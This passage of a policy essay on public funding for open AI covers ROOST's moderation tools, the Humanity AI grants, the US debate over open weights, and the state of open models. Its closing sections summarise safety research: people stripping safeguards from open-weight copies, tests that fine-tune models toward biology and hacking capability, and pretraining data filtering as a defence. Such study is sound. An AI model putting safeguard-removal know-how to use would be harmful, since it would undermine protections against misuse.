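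ROOST also runs a "model community", a shared collection of open models that classify content. OpenAI contributed gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies whatever written policy a platform gives it. Roblox, Mistral and smaller companies such as Zentropi and Musubi have added others. In mid-2026 ROOST began working with Mila, a government-supported research institute in Quebec, on software to detect chatbot conversations that encourage suicide or self-harm. In statements published by Mila (2026), the Canadian and French ministers responsible for AI praised the agreement but did not mention new funding.

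### What ROOST lacks

ROOST has made the least progress on some of the child-safety work it prioritised at launch. Fingerprints catch only images that investigators already know about, so newly made images get through. Shen reported "repeated pleas" for an open classifier that could recognise new abuse images. François (2025), in *ROOST in Review*, acknowledged that some of the most urgently needed open tools for child safety still did not exist. By May 2026 ROOST had decided to help distribute other people's new detection methods rather than develop its own.

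This is a sensible choice for a small organisation, but it leaves the hardest problem to others. In November ROOST announced research, led by AI and child safety expert Rebecca Portnoff, into how accurate existing detection tools are. ROOST calls the research independent, although Portnoff was one of the first members of its technical committee.

Staffing is a more immediate weakness. In May 2026 ROOST had still not hired any full-time engineers for its development team and was relying partly on outside contributors. Strait had warned that companies have long used open-source communities as free labour, and volunteers who fix Coop do save work for any business that uses it. He also thought openness could make competition fairer when it gave other organisations something large companies already had. ROOST fits that description well, because Kyodo gains more from Coop than a company that can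 afford to build its own version.

ROOST's funders have a say in its technical direction. Its technical committee, whose members serve for eighteen months, includes the head of OpenAI's safety product team. Roblox's head of safety engineering co-chairs it with ROOST's chief technology officer. OpenAI and Roblox are both founding partners. Other committee members came from Bluesky, GitHub and Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit. The journalist Maria Ressa, a prominent critic of social media companies, joined the separate board of directors in 2026.

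The companies get good publicity while giving up little, since Discord can give away Osprey and keep using it. A committee with so many engineers from large platforms might also neglect small ones. ROOST acknowledges in its roadmap that Coop's commercial origins had made it hard for small teams to install. The developers simplified installation for version 1.0, which suggests they listen to smaller users. A request from those users that OpenAI or Roblox opposed would be a harder test.

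ROOST achieved a lot with little money because companies had already paid to write much of the software. A small fund can do the same wherever an owner is willing to donate or sell something useful. But nobody has a finished collection of Amazonian speech to donate or sell, so Current AI's grantees have to build one from scratch.

### Humanity AI

Humanity AI, a $500 million coalition of ten American foundations, has chosen different priorities. Its members include the Ford and MacArthur foundations and the Omidyar Network, all of which also support Current AI, directly or through the AI Collaborative. In May 2026, Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* set out the coalition's first awards, worth $8 million. Ten organisations received $500,000 each. The remaining $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by the research group Data & Society that will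 host discussions in libraries about how people want their communities to use AI.

Humanity AI's ten grants are mostly for policy research, journalism, civil rights and education, and none is mainly for building an open dataset or model. They total $8 million, or 1.6 per cent of the coalition's $500 million, so Humanity AI, like Current AI, is a large fund that has been slow to spend. Its money may do more to reduce AI companies' market power, however, because some of it pays for people who press governments to regulate them.

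Two of the recipients, AI Now and DAIR, employ critics of Current AI, so some of the same foundations support both the fund and its critics. This is healthier than funding only people who praise it, but it also shows how few donors the field has. A critic who wants Current AI to find more independent backers may depend on those same foundations for a salary.

The May announcement also promised a $10 million open call for the summer. Humanity AI (2026) opened it on 10 September and appears to have named no winners by early December. Projects that use AI models will have priority if those models are open, so some of the money may eventually support open AI. But Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) is limited to work based in the United States on education, jobs and culture, so a group recording speech in Kenya could not apply.

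## Objections from Washington, from the market and from safety

Most of Current AI's private donors are American, but the US government did not endorse the fund. Since the Paris summit, American officials have repeatedly attacked international attempts to govern AI, while mostly encouraging companies to release open models.

### The American government's position

More than 60 countries signed the Paris summit's joint statement, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025). Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: making American AI the world's gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias and helping workers. The list includes neither support for shared funding of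 open AI nor opposition to it.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. He repeated the point in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026): "We totally reject global governance of AI." He accused the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance of maintaining an atmosphere of fear, and advised countries against joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

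Some critics might call Current AI symbolic too, but Kratsios did not mention it, and no American official appears to have rejected it publicly. Current AI is a voluntary fund that gives grants and does not govern anybody. The United States endorsed the New Delhi summit's non-binding declaration, which took note of two voluntary AI commons. Brookings (2026) read the endorsement as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation. Guterres's proposed fund is more likely to meet American resistance, because UN bodies would help run it.

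Kratsios disagrees with Bdeir about what countries should build. She wants an open version of every layer of AI, whereas he warned governments against isolating themselves to try to rebuild everything from scratch. He offered them American chips, data centres and models instead, with help from American development lenders. "They build it; it's yours," he said. He is right that few countries could make their own advanced chips. But the US government's suspension of access to Mythos a few months later showed why buyers might want AI that Washington cannot cut off.

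A country can meet that need by running an open model on its own servers, and Washington has promoted American ones. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weights AI, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. The Jerusalem Post reported that under the plan the administration wanted developers to let anyone in the world download and modify such models. In New Delhi, Kratsios suggested that other countries adapt American open models to their own languages and cultures.

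### The summer debate over open weights

American policy became less clear in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, a capable and cheap open-weights model. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which draws on an Axios report, describes officials weighing procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings that would discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing their technology without a licence.

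On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published a letter defending open weights. They warned against "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or push innovation abroad (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and the three companies that had not signed earn much of their AI revenue from closed models.

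In June, an executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to powerful models before release, mainly to look for cybersecurity risks. On 4 August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the scheme would cover only closed models. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials told companies the same day that they were considering adding open ones. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the level of the most capable systems. The administration had not published the scheme by mid-October, so Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered.

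Mozilla said in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". That remains accurate, but in November officials were considering making American companies say publicly when they use Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to open weights, so the industry evidently does not regard the matter as settled.

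An international coalition can therefore expect little American public money, though it can proceed without American permission. It should choose its base models carefully, because a disclosure rule might make American partners reluctant to join a project built on Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen. Apertus, which Current AI's chatbot already uses, would give them less reason to worry.

### If companies give models away

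In their July letter, hosted by Microsoft (2026), the American companies wrote that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own. This is a good argument for leaving open weights legal, but also an argument against spending public money on another model.

Companies have commercial reasons to release models for free. A free model creates demand for Nvidia's chips and cloud companies' servers, and a new lab can use one to attract developers who may later pay for its hosted service. The public gets a valuable model at no direct cost, and no government could reasonably spend hundreds of millions of dollars merely to produce a worse one.

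By September 2026 open models were very good. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader at 60 per cent of the price. Its comparison with Anthropic's Fable 5 gives a gap of two points at 30 per cent of the price. Mozilla and the research group Epoch AI both estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months, though the gap reopens whenever a closed laboratory releases a new model.

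The gap is larger on some tasks than the averages suggest. Kimi K3 led in building websites and nearly matched the best closed model in a test of command-line work. In professional work such as reports and analysis, Fable 5 led by 92 points on a chess-style rating scale, which means expert judges would prefer its work about 63 per cent of the time. A ministry drafting legislation might pay for that difference, but a clinic that needs appointment reminders in Hausa probably would not.

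Developers have released more open models since then, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo. Supporters of public funding reply that companies can stop releasing them. Alibaba, whose open Qwen models are among the most widely used, launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing its weights. People could keep using the older Qwen models, but these would gradually fall behind. DeepSeek made a milder change in August, when it raised the price of its hosted service by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. Openness protected customers in that case because other companies can run DeepSeek's published models and charge less.

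American, Chinese and French developers all release open weights and compete with one another, so a simultaneous retreat by every company seems unlikely. But in August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. A decision in Beijing could leave OpenRouter's customers, who are among the developers most likely to build on open models, with far fewer good choices.

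Companies also withhold information about the models they do release. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Without that account, a researcher cannot tell whether a model did well on a test because its training data contained the answers. Apertus, a model built by a publicly funded team, comes with such an account.

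The same page describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Those recordings are still needed when Amazon or Moonshot releases a free model, but the model makes them more useful, because the broadcaster can adapt it and spend its money on speech data.

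The case for public money is less clear for tools and maintenance. In a survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, but open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach finished products. Developers complained most about computing costs (27 per cent), security and compliance (26 per cent) and maintenance (24 per cent). Only 17 per cent said the models were not good enough. Companies can sell hosting and support to customers who can pay, so a public fund should focus on shared work that nobody can easily charge for, such as tests of how well models handle a neglected language.

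Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, quotes the computer scientist Ben Recht, who calls open weights "a nice first step" towards research that does not depend on the big laboratories. Recht thinks such research also needs people, data and computing power. Kelkar adds a warning from the history of free software, whose founders hoped to free computer users but mainly freed developers. A coalition that pays only for models could repeat this, since a Hausa-speaking farmer gains nothing from weights until somebody turns them into a service.

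### Marginal risk

Safety researchers worry about public models because developers of open weights cannot suspend an abusive user or correct a weakness for everyone at once, as a company that runs a closed model can. People can also remove the safeguards from their own copies.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging the release of an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. If an untrained person has a 2 per cent chance of completing some harmful project with a search engine and today's models, and a 2.1 per cent chance with a new model as well, the marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. An assessor would also ask how well existing defences work and how easily people could strengthen them. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the research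 and found too little evidence to measure marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

The approach can miss risk that builds up when many developers use it one after another. If ten models each add a tenth of a percentage point, every developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but together the models have raised the risk from 2 to 3 per cent. Regulators therefore need to watch the total risk as well as what each release adds.

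The objection about irreversible release applies mainly to capable models, and less to datasets and moderation tools, which carry other risks. A collection of Hausa speech carries privacy risks, but it does not give anyone a new way to attack a power station, and funders can decline to pay for datasets on hazardous subjects. If abusers learn to evade an open moderation tool, they can hurt people badly, especially children, but the platform can still change its rules.

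### Filtering and testing

One possible safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 further training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and they performed no worse on unrelated tasks.

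Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. At the rental price assumed earlier for Apertus, that would be under $120,000, which a public developer could easily afford. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if a user or a search tool supplied it in the prompt. The models were also small, and a larger one might work out some of the missing material from ordinary science. Hacking would probably be harder to filter out than biology, because it draws heavily on general programming skill, which a model also needs for ordinary software work.

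Direct evidence about people is scarcer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

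The trial is reassuring about models no stronger than those of mid-2025, and Apertus is weaker than those. But so few people in either group finished that the trial cannot rule out a moderate benefit even from the models it tested. It also provides little evidence about the strongest open models of December 2026, because developers have had more than a year to improve on the models tested.

### Whether a public laboratory should publish

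The safety objection is therefore weakest against the models that public bodies have built so far. Apertus adds almost no risk when anyone can download the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro. But its limited capability also means it adds little independence for a government that wants frontier AI, because it cannot do much of what that government now buys from American companies. A jointly funded "CERN for AI" might provide that independence, but its members would have to decide whether to publish weights that nobody could later withdraw.

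Staged release would give them time. The laboratory could first admit a few outside testers, then let the public use the model through a hosted service, and publish the weights only if no serious problems appeared. OpenAI released its early language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019. However, a hosted service only shows how people misuse a model with its safeguards in place, and the danger after publication comes from people who remove them.

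Another proposal is to publish a model's weights only if its dangerous capabilities fall below a set level. Testers would have to imitate a determined abuser, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, the researchers trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its high-risk threshold, and was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models.

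A public laboratory could also wait to release a model until other open models matched it. At the current lag of about four months, waiting would keep the marginal risk low, and the model would still be useful when released. In the meantime, member governments could use it on secure servers. Countries outside the coalition would have to ask for access, roughly as they do now with American companies. If other developers stopped publishing their models, the laboratory might never release its own.

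Whichever rule the members choose, they should agree on it before training starts and let independent testers apply it. Once governments have spent tens of billions on a model, some will want to publish it as proof of success and others will want to keep it for their own industries.
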